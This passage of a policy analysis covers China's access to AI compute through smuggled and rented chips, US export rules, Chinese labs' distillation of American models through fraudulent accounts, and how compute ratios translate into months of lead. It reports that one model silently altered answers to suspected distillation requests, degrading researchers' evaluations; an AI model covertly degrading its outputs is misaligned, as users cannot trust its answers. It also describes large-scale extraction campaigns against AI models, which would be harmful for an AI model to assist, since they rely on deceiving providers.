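On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Selling restricted American chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise, and reporters for two American newspapers found between 70 and 100 of them in 2024. Sales per dealer are less certain, so Epoch AI used a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added chips that companies bring in without a dealer, for a median estimate of 700,000 H100e.

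Combining the two sides gives a median of 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median was about as much compute as xAI, a leading American lab, had at the time. The rough agreement between the two sides is somewhat reassuring, but they are not independent, because some of the same shipments and press investigations appear in both. The combined range is also narrower than either side's range, which would be justified only if the errors on the two sides were largely unrelated.

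ChinaTalk's lower figure, 452,000 H100e, comes from a similar method. The two estimates differ less in the number of chips (378,000 against Epoch AI's 466,000) than in computing power, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips belong to Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell generation. Such estimates are sensitive to new evidence. News of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch AI puts smuggled chips at roughly a third of China's compute, twice the share in ChinaTalk's table, mainly because it excludes rented chips from the total.

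Nvidia doesn't service smuggled chips, so a large cluster of them may be harder to keep running than the same number of rented ones. How much this matters depends on how well engineers outside Nvidia can repair its hardware, which ChinaTalk considers an open question.

### Remote access

American export law governs the movement of goods, software and technology. A Malaysian company that bought Nvidia chips was importing a controlled good, but when it rented them to a Chinese lab, the chips stayed in Malaysia and the lab received only the results of its calculations. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes the older Commerce Department guidance, under which the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

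One exception dates from May 2025, when Commerce warned data centers about training models for Chinese companies if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. Commerce now also maintains that exporters already needed a license if a Chinese company was going to use more than half of a data center's computing power remotely, and it has invited violators to report themselves. Anthropic groups remote access with smuggling under the heading "illicit and evasive compute access", although it acknowledges that the controls did not cover remote access.

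ChinaTalk estimates renting at 1.03 million H100e, the largest of the three channels. Zakaria assigned a range to each known cluster, added a multiplier for unreported clusters, and had a computer repeatedly draw random values from these ranges. Southeast Asia accounts for the largest share. The most uncertain part is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves the American company Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would answer.

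Chinese labs can probably use these chips for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk doubts it because sending data over long distances causes delays. During training, chips exchange data mostly with other chips in the same data center, so the engineers' distance makes little difference. Joining several distant data centers for one training run would be harder. Chinese companies have also done large-scale training on such chips. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asia, and Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, trains on rented chips and prefers foreign providers.

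### What closing the channels would change

ChinaTalk compares China's 2.84 million H100e with Epoch AI's world total of about 20 million. That leaves 17.16 million for the rest of the world, an advantage of 6 to 1. Without the smuggled and rented chips, Chinese companies would have 1.36 million H100e (0.46 + 0.90), less than half of the 2.84 million. Others would use the remaining 1.48 million, raising the rest of the world's total to 18.64 million and its advantage to about 14 to 1.

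| Case, using the April 2026 totals | China's H100e | Rest of the world | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All channels as they were | 2.84 million | 17.16 million | 6 to 1 |
| Without rented chips | 1.81 million | 18.19 million | 10 to 1 |
| Without rented or smuggled chips | 1.36 million | 18.64 million | 14 to 1 |
| All channels as they were, plus a million new H200s | 3.84 million | 17.16 million | 4.5 to 1 |

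New rules could make data centers cut off Chinese tenants, but the US government cannot retrieve chips that are already in China. For the chips that existed in April, new rules could therefore have raised the American advantage to 10 to 1 at most. Better enforcement against smuggling would take effect gradually, as the old chips wear out or become outdated. Depending on where the true figure falls in ChinaTalk's range, the advantage with all channels open could be as small as 3 to 1 or as large as 10 to 1.

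Anthropic writes that America would have roughly 11 times more compute than China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. It credits the figure to "one study" and does not explain which chips the study counted, or in which year. ChinaTalk's totals can produce the same ratio. The Institute for Progress puts about 75% of the world's AI compute in the United States, which would be 15 million of ChinaTalk's worldwide total of 20 million H100e. That is about 11 times the 1.36 million that China would have without smuggled or rented chips. The match may be a coincidence, but it makes Anthropic's figure plausible as a comparison between the United States alone and a China without those chips. If they are included, the same calculation gives about 5.

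Other published ratios are much higher. In another analysis, the Institute for Progress estimates that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. The higher figure is based on the speed of Blackwell chips with 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process than the 8-bit numbers used for the lower figure. McGuire's 4% for Huawei implies a ratio of 25 to 1, but it compares two companies, not two countries.

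These larger ratios describe one year's production, while the ratios of 6, 11 and 14 describe the chips that have accumulated over several years. The accumulated stock includes chips that China bought when it could still get nearly the best, so its ratio is lower and lags behind, though it could now rise quickly. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 production at 23 million H100e, more than ChinaTalk counted in the whole world in April. If a year of Nvidia's and Huawei's production at the 2026 rate were added to the April stock, with no smuggled or rented chips on China's side, the advantage would rise from 14 to 1 to almost 19 to 1.

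None of these ratios separates training from other uses. The Institute for Progress cites an expectation that running models for users will take up to two-thirds of all compute this year. The distinction matters for China because some of the chips it uses are much better for training than others. The H20s are best at serving users, and Chinese labs have had trouble training on Huawei's chips, while the rented clusters in Southeast Asia contain some of Nvidia's newest chips. Losing remote access would therefore probably reduce China's training capacity by a larger share than its total compute.

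### New rules and bills since May 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule, took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know that it will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries. A data center that already has its chips also needs a license if it starts serving these customers on that scale. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that using an intermediary doesn't remove the requirement.

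The license threshold is roughly 750 H100s, and data centers that share work count as one. To keep using a million H100-equivalents without licenses, Chinese companies would have to spread them over more than 1,300 unconnected data centers, none with nearly enough chips to train a frontier model. If a data center will not identify its customers, the exporter is presumed to know of a violation.

The channel is still open for now. Data centers that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a license, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). Commerce will decide case by case, so the effect depends on how many licenses it grants. It also exempts systems that only rank or recommend products and content, if the exporter reports the arrangement.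 That exemption could let a company such as ByteDance keep a good deal of foreign capacity, and inspectors would have to check that nobody used it to train a language model.

The same rule addresses smuggling by requiring licenses for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary. Four days after the rule took effect, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries.

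The rule may be open to a legal challenge. WilmerHale questions whether Commerce has the authority to regulate rentals of computing power, because the department had supported a bill that would grant it that authority. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the bill, the Remote Access Security Act, has passed the House, but it has not become law.

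Congress may settle the question through another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which began as a measure to give Congress 30 days to block certain chip licenses. The White House has since added provisions against remote access, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The act is due to be included in the defense bill with the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. Lau and colleagues describe its ban on selling China the most advanced chips as permanent. Eastland, writing a few days later, reports a ban of at least 18 months on chips of Blackwell caliber. If the president signs the bill in December, 18 months would end in June 2028, midway through the year Anthropic's scenarios describe. The H200 is a generation older than Blackwell, so Commerce could apparently keep licensing it.

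The Chip Security Act, which is aimed at smuggling, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking or inventorying advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to install software that can locate the processors. Tracking would expose a case like Megaspeed's sooner, but it would not affect the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have already delivered.

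Much of the political pressure behind these measures came from a scandal at Nvidia. In late October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed that a former Megaspeed executive close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing calls the allegation unfounded.

The first reports of the rule's effects concern two Chinese labs and rely on anonymous sources. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report, attributes the delay partly to American labs' defenses against distillation. Zhipu then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year. The new rule does not seem to have caused the first delay, but one source expects it to push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or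 later.

Moonshot depends more on foreign chips. The company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. A source told Reuters that capacity inside China could not make up the difference. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe, where the same licensing threshold applies. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, may not appear until mid-2027.

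Limits on remote access may hurt Moonshot and Alibaba more than other Chinese labs. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that the two companies rely more on foreign data centers than their competitors, many of which train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, though the move to domestic chips could make Chinese labs less vulnerable to American restrictions later. He expects limits on remote access to mainly hold back pretraining, the long first stage that gives a flagship model its basic abilities. Defenses against distillation affect the refinement that follows, so he thinks they are likely to slow the smaller updates between flagships first.

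## Copying American models and using them for research

Chinese labs also use American models for distillation and as research tools, which Anthropic calls "illicit model access". They need only an account to do this, not American chips of their own.

### What one model learns from another

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Distillation originally meant only training a "student" model to reproduce the probabilities of a stronger "teacher". Companies that sell access to their models do not reveal enough information for this. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, describes the usual substitute in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects. A lab sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model to predict them.

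The student must already be a capable model. Distilled answers matter most early in post-training, the refinement that follows pretraining. In this step, called supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of good work. It might learn how to break a problem into steps or when to use a software tool. The most valuable examples include the teacher's reasoning trace, the working it writes out before it answers. American companies hide or summarize these traces. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models* that answers without them would be very hard to train on.

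Imitation does not give the student the teacher's parameters, code or training data. It also cannot replace reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts problems and the lab adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. The student has to generate these attempts, which Lambert writes takes most of the computation in this stage. A teacher can score the attempts, but he considers this messy and the best models too expensive for it. Imitating a strong teacher also sometimes makes the student worse.

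A distilled model can also outperform the model it was copied from, so copying does not by itself keep Chinese labs behind American ones. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* (2026) describes a test of finding and exploiting known software flaws in which Zhipu's GLM 5.1 outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, the model Zhipu had allegedly distilled it from.

### Three practices

*Ordinary distillation* is common throughout the industry. Anthropic distills its own models into smaller, cheaper ones. In *The distillation panic*, Lambert writes that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and quotes Elon Musk admitting in court that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. American companies generally forbid customers from using their models' answers to build a competing model, but they have rarely enforced the rule.

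*Mass collection through fraudulent accounts* uses the same training method but differs in scale and in its use of deception. Anthropic does not sell Claude to Chinese companies, so Chinese labs get access through resellers and false identities.

For *research assistance*, a lab's engineers can use Claude as any software company would, without copying it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, says Alibaba's staff used Claude to develop internal infrastructure, study model designs and build practice environments for reinforcement learning. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, used it to launch and monitor training runs.

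In scenario two, research assistance helps Chinese labs approach parity, but Anthropic gives no measurement of how much it contributes. This assistance could matter more as models do more of the research. It is also harder to prevent than distillation, because the lab wants ordinary working code and does not need the model's hidden reasoning. To prevent it, Anthropic would have to establish who the customer is.

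### What Anthropic has disclosed

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic linked the accounts to the labs through IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, and other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic used the metadata to trace accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

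The September report accused seven Chinese labs and gave much larger numbers.

| Lab | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
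| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |

The seventh lab, SenseTime, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic had already written to two US senators about Alibaba in June. At that time it counted 28.8 million exchanges from almost 25,000 accounts, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

Not every exchange produced a new training example, since Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as their own models' work and saved exchanges for training. Anthropic has described its evidence in some detail but has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check which lab was behind which account.

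Moonshot denied in July that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model, telling a Chinese newspaper that the gains came from changes to the model's architecture, The Business Times reports. Even if that is true, Moonshot could have collected Claude's answers. Several other leading Chinese labs also deny that they advanced through distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's paper cites Chinese sources that disagree with the labs, including an article in a state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" on which the labs depend.

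### How much Chinese labs depend on distillation

Ding lists this dependence among the paper's unfounded assumptions, but his brief argument doesn't address how much the labs gain from copying. He refers readers to Lambert's warning about the wording of the debate, and he doubts that a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books is the right one to complain.

Lambert assumed that each exchange in the February disclosure contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives a total of 150 to 400 billion. By comparison, Olmo 3, an open model he helped build, used 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning. He concluded that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected enough to improve their models meaningfully, but that distillation was still not a crucial factor. By August he thought its importance was declining because reinforcement learning now contributed more of a model's final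 performance. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) likewise calls distilled data a fantastic start for training a model to reason but "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress.

Newer figures have weakened some of the skeptics' evidence. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) pointed out that DeepSeek was among China's strongest developers despite collecting so few exchanges. Anthropic has since reported 80 times as many in two weeks of July alone. But those exchanges cannot have helped DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was already out in May, so part of the skeptics' argument still holds.

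Anthropic replies that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than the labs had collected, but it gives no figures. The delays that followed stronger defenses are better evidence. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was late, and a source told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed Moonshot's development. The warning that the American lead might grow to nine months seems to come from DeepSeek staff, who reportedly estimated the effect of a complete block on distillation. The South Korean broadcaster SBS cites The Information for that estimate in *"우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*.

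All these reports rely on anonymous sources, and new chip restrictions came at about the same time. Still, they suggest that distillation matters more than Beren thinks, even if Chinese labs could continue without it. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, the investor Kevin Xu expects that losing it would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent labs most, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data. But Alibaba, one of the largest of those companies, ran the biggest distillation campaign that Anthropic has measured.

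Xu has also suggested that some distillation may benefit American labs, because Chinese developers who rely on it may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. A complete block would force them to learn. This argument resembles the one about chip controls and self-sufficiency, and it too is stronger for the 2030s than for 2028.

### Whether fewer chips would hinder distillation

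Anthropic's claim that tighter chip controls would also impair distillation depends on a "minimum threshold of compute", but the company does not say how high the threshold is. Collecting the answers requires very little computing power in China, since chips serving the American model generate them. The cost of training on them can be estimated with a common rule of thumb, six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For the upper end of Lambert's range, 400 billion tokens, and a student that uses 40 billion parameters for each token, the total is:

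6 × 40 billion × 400 billion ≈ 10²³ operations

An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 1,000 of them would finish in about three days. With 750, roughly the number at which the November rule on foreign data centers begins to require a license, it would take about four days. No plausible chip control would leave a major Chinese lab with fewer chips than that.

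Pretraining and reinforcement learning take much more computing power than distillation. A lab with fewer chips would start with a weaker student model and could do less with what it had copied. To that extent, Anthropic is right. But a shortage of chips also makes distillation more attractive because, as Lambert points out, paying for another company's model is one of the few ways a lab with more money than chips can get more computing power, and it is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors. Chip controls alone would probably lead Chinese labs to distill more but gain less from it.

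### Anthropic's defenses

The defenses have caused trouble for legitimate users too. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, the model altered its answers to suspected distillation requests without notice. Researchers objected that this could distort their evaluations. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible After Apology* (2026) reported that Anthropic apologized and said Fable 5 would instead visibly hand such requests to an older model. Visible safeguards may be easier for distillers to probe.

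Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that, by October, newer methods had cut the data distillers obtained by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reported that the company also said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts and that the system wrongly flagged legitimate use less than 0.1% of the time.

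Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day. If a lab kept up that pace, a 90% cut would leave it with about nine million exchanges a month, more than twice what Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February. A 99% cut would leave 900,000, still close to the usual size of a fine-tuning dataset, which Lambert puts at about a million prompts. But the quality of the data may suffer more than the quantity. Employees of Chinese AI companies told The Information that distillation that fully reveals the reasoning of the best American models was becoming almost impossible.

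Some of the copying has moved to other companies' models. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model. According to a Reuters source, Moonshot has begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models. These shifts support Anthropic's recommendation that American labs share information about attacks, since one company's defenses do little if its competitors' models are nearly as good and easier to copy.

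### Laws and access restrictions

In a memo of 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy warned of "industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities. The same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which proposes sanctions.

Lambert fears that such measures will hurt Americans more than Chinese labs. He calls "distillation attack" a horrible term because it associates a standard technique with crime, and he would call the misconduct "jailbreaking" or "abuse" instead. A broad law could expose academics and small companies to legal risk, or effectively ban the Chinese open-weight models many of them build on. Replacing those models would take at least six months, and Chinese labs would probably keep distilling anyway.

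Anthropic and the White House both say they do not object to ordinary distillation. Anthropic objects only to covert, unauthorized collection on an industrial scale, and Michael Kratsios's White House memo called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. An open letter on open-weight models nevertheless urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate techniques with misappropriation. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic did not sign the letter and published its own response.

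These assurances don't settle what a law would prohibit. Anthropic wants Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, and Lambert's fears would be much less warranted if the law targeted the fraud rather than the training method. Sokhansanj recommends that approach. Copyright is a poor fit because AI systems cannot be authors, and trade secret law is a poor fit because any account holder can obtain ordinary answers. The federal law against computer hacking could apply when someone uses false accounts to return after a company has cut off access. Sokhansanj wrote in July that the trade secret argument would be different if distillers had obtained full hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence that they had. Anthropic's September report alleges that several labs did, which may strengthen the trade secret argument.

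The surest defense is to limit who can use a model. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which it had released to the public. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. According to eWeek, the restriction on Fable 5 came on 12 June, two days after Anthropic's letter about Alibaba. By September Anthropic was describing Fable as its top generally accessible model, so the restriction does not seem to have kept it off the market for long. Unless companies verify identities, rules based on a customer's country do little against labs that already hide their location. Such rules also exclude paying customers abroad, whom Anthropic's third policy is meant to win over.

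## How more computing power becomes a lead measured in months

Anthropic estimates that the American advantage in compute would be about 11 to 1 if Washington tightens its restrictions. It explains why more chips lead to better models, but it gives no calculation to get from that ratio to a lead of 12 to 24 months. Other sources make the calculation possible, and the result supports the lower half of the range much better than the upper half.

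### From chips to better models

Anthropic starts from scaling laws, under which a model's performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the computing power that goes into it. Each step in capability therefore takes several times as much compute as the last. A lab with ten times its competitor's chips is a fixed number of steps ahead, whether the two labs own thousands of chips or millions.

Labs also need chips for experiments. Researchers test new designs, data and training methods on small models before they risk a large training run, and a lab with more chips can test more ideas. The ones that work are called algorithmic improvements, and they let a model reach the same capability with less computing power. As AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* notes, models of AI progress usually separate growth in compute from progress in algorithms. Multiplying the two gives what researchers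 call effective compute:

effective compute = computing power × algorithmic efficiency

The last step is automated research. As models do more of the coding and experimenting, a lab with better models and more chips to run them on can build the next model sooner.

Scaling laws alone would produce a constant lead as long as the ratio of chips stayed the same. Anthropic expects the lead to grow because experiments and automated research should also give the leader better algorithms.

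### Converting a ratio into months

The Institute for Progress has come closest to deriving the lead from compute, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives the fullest account of its work. The institute estimated that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, it calculated that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that distillation lets the Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months.

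Other accounts repeat these figures but differ on what the figure of 16 measures. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* describes it as computing power for training, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* as China's AI computing power in general. The difference matters because when ChinaTalk counted all chips in April, the rest of the world led China by only 6 to 1.

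If the lead grows with the logarithm of the ratio, the institute's result becomes a rule:

lead in months = 13 × log(ratio) ÷ log(16)

Each doubling of the ratio adds three and a quarter months to the lead. This is equivalent to assuming that effective compute at the frontier grows about 13-fold a year, since a lab 12 months behind has one year of that growth to make up. 80,000 Hours compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That fits the rule, because four times the chips would reduce the ratio from 16:1 to 4:1 and the lead from 13 months to 6.5.

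| Ratio of compute | Where the ratio comes from | Lead by the rule, without distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 1 | All chips in April 2026, rest of the world against China | 8 months |
| 11 to 1 | Anthropic's figure | 11 months |
| 13 to 1 | Needed for the lower end of scenario one | 12 months |
| 14 to 1 | April 2026 without China's rented and smuggled chips | 12 months |
| 16 to 1 | Top American labs against Chinese labs | 13 months |
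| 100 to 1 | Nvidia's 2028 output against what Huawei can make with Chinese memory | 22 months |
| 170 to 1 | Needed for the upper end of scenario one | 24 months |

Anthropic's own figure for the ratio of computing power gives a lead of just under 12 months, and only if distillation stops completely. Extending the lead from 12 to 24 months requires a ratio 13 times as large, because each additional month multiplies the required ratio.

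The rule is calibrated on labs, so it is more reliable for changes in the ratio than for national totals. In the April count, removing China's rented and smuggled chips raises the ratio from 6 to 14, which adds four months to the lead. Removing only the rented chips adds about 2.5 months. Ending distillation completely would add 6.5 months. Removing all the rented and smuggled chips and ending distillation would therefore extend the lead from about 6.5 months today to about 17. If Chinese companies kept the chips already smuggled to them, and the defenses against distillation were only half effective, the lead would be about 12 months.

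A lead close to 24 months would require Chinese labs to rely almost entirely on Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will produce 100 times as much computing power as Huawei can with Chinese memory, which would imply a lead of 22 months. But that ratio covers only one year's production, and Chinese labs will still have the American chips they already own. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* goes further than Anthropic and predicts a lead of "years, not months" if Washington closes every loophole. By the rule, such a lead would be very hard to achieve by 2028.

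A more generous conversion comes close to Anthropic's range. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from November 2025, equates ten times the compute with a lead of one to two years. An 11-to-1 compute advantage would then give a lead of 12.5 to 25 months. Anthropic may have reasoned similarly, or the match may be a coincidence. The upper end is hard to reconcile with the record. At two years for each factor of ten, a 16-fold advantage would produce a lead of 29 months, and Chinese labs would have had to recover more than 22 of those months through copying and other help.

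Analysts also use "months" to measure delays in China's compute. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates how much later Chinese companies will reach a given number of chips because of the November rule on foreign data centers. For every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule actually stops, the delay by the end of 2028 grows by a bit more than a month, so a six-month delay would mean stopping somewhat more than half of that compute.

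Losing chips delays a lab's capability by less time than it takes to replace them. Rented clusters make up about a third of the compute that Chinese labs can use for their most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk. The Institute for Progress expects China's total compute to grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100 equivalents during 2027, as Live Trading News' *United States vs China* (2026) reports. At that pace, replacing a lost third would take seven or eight months. But the loss would multiply the American compute advantage by only 1.5, which by the rule adds about two months to the capability lead.

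### Whether better algorithms can replace chips

Anthropic argues that better algorithms come from compute and multiply its effect, but are "not a substitute for it". This is its answer to observers who expect a chip shortage to push Chinese labs toward more efficient methods.

The multiplication doesn't support the last part of that sentence. If effective compute is computing power times efficiency, a lab with half its competitor's chips and twice its efficiency has the same effective compute. Anthropic's conclusion therefore also depends on the claim that Chinese labs will not have better algorithms than American ones.

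There are good reasons to believe that claim. ChinaTalk cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect labs with less compute to find improvements faster than labs that can run more experiments. China has produced some well-known efficiency gains, but American labs can adopt them too and apply them to more chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of the measured progress may come from a handful of changes that bring larger gains at larger scale. If so, a lab with more chips would gain more from the same change.

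However, a lab that is behind does not have to discover the improvements itself. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how ideas reach labs with less compute through gossip, researchers who change jobs, and attempts to reconstruct a method from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other labs released their own. Even without the details, a lab that knows a method works can concentrate its effort on it.

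Labs can also save money by waiting. The leading labs pay high prices for new datasets and practice environments for reinforcement learning, which suppliers often sell more widely and for much less some months later. ChinaTalk calls all these advantages, together with distillation, "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. It suspects that drafting is worth somewhat more than the 6.5 months the Institute for Progress attributes to distillation alone. Epoch AI's suggestion that most progress in "algorithms" may really be progress in data quality supports this view, since a lab can buy or copy data.

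The strongest numbers against Anthropic come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It compares the training compute of models that reached the same score on a capabilities index at different dates. The compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the author combines the results. The author expects it to fall about 20-fold over the next year.

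At 20-fold progress a year, a lab with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could match today's best model in 11 months without adding any chips. At 60-fold it would take eight months, and at threefold, a much lower estimate that has also been part of the debate, two and a half years. If Chinese labs' compute also grows as fast as the Institute for Progress expects for 2027, the delay at 20-fold progress falls to about nine months.

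These estimates are shaky. One commenter on the forum version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thought the headline figure was too high but that threefold was too low. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some common assumptions can change estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten. Some of the later models in such comparisons probably learned from the answers of stronger models, so part of the measured progress may be due to distillation.

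The case against Anthropic is stronger than its reply suggests, because fast catch-up progress shortens the lead that any given ratio of chips can produce. But such progress helps a lab reach a level that another lab has already reached, so it does not show that Chinese labs could take the lead with fewer chips.

### What would break the rule

The rule extends a single estimate far beyond the conditions it came from. Nobody has observed two competing countries with a compute ratio of 170 to 1, and the effect of a gap that large might not be logarithmic. A lab with fewer than some minimum number of chips may be unable to train the newest kind of model at all.

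Labs have also changed how they use their chips. Qian cites an estimate that pretraining fell from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026, while post-training rose from about 5% to 55%. If capability grows at a different rate with compute in reinforcement learning than it did in pretraining, the historical relationship between compute and capability no longer holds. Reinforcement learning is also where trailing labs have the most to gain. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains that Chinese labs can distill skills that American models acquired through this expensive training.

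The estimate for distillation rests on little evidence. ChinaTalk writes that the Institute for Progress calibrated it partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. Hindustan Times describes a DeepSeek result of this type, in which 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. Weak models can gain more from distillation than models already near the frontier, so such experiments could overstate how much it helps the leading Chinese labs. In that case, something else explains why the gap is only half what the ratio of chips predicts, and stopping distillation would add less than 6.5 months to the lead.

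The lead also depends on how concentrated each country's compute is, because a single lab trains the best model, not a whole country. Several competing companies own the American compute, although Hindustan Times reports that each American tech giant has more than all its Chinese competitors combined. If Beijing made four equally large Chinese labs pool their chips, the combined lab's compute disadvantage would fall to a quarter of what each lab faced alone, and under the rule the American lead would shrink by 6.5 months.

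Automated research could make the lead longer than the rule implies. The rule assumes that both sides progress at the same pace. If American models began to speed up American research and Chinese labs had nothing comparable, the lead would grow even if the ratio of American to Chinese chips stayed constant. Without such an effect, the lead would keep growing only if the ratio did too. If the American advantage in compute doubled every year, the lead would grow by only about three months a year.

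### Why measurements of the gap disagree

| Measure | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, Chinese against American models | Since 2023 | Seven months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, open-weight against closed models | Since January 2026 | Four months on average, or 8 points |
| Arena votes, as cited in Stanford's AI Index | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Spring 2026 | About eight months |
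| UK AI Security Institute, leading Chinese open-weight models | July 2026 | Four to seven months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | November 2026 | 65 points against 47 |

Epoch AI scores models on an index and measures how long Chinese models take to match the scores of American ones. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level in November 2025 with a score of 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind.

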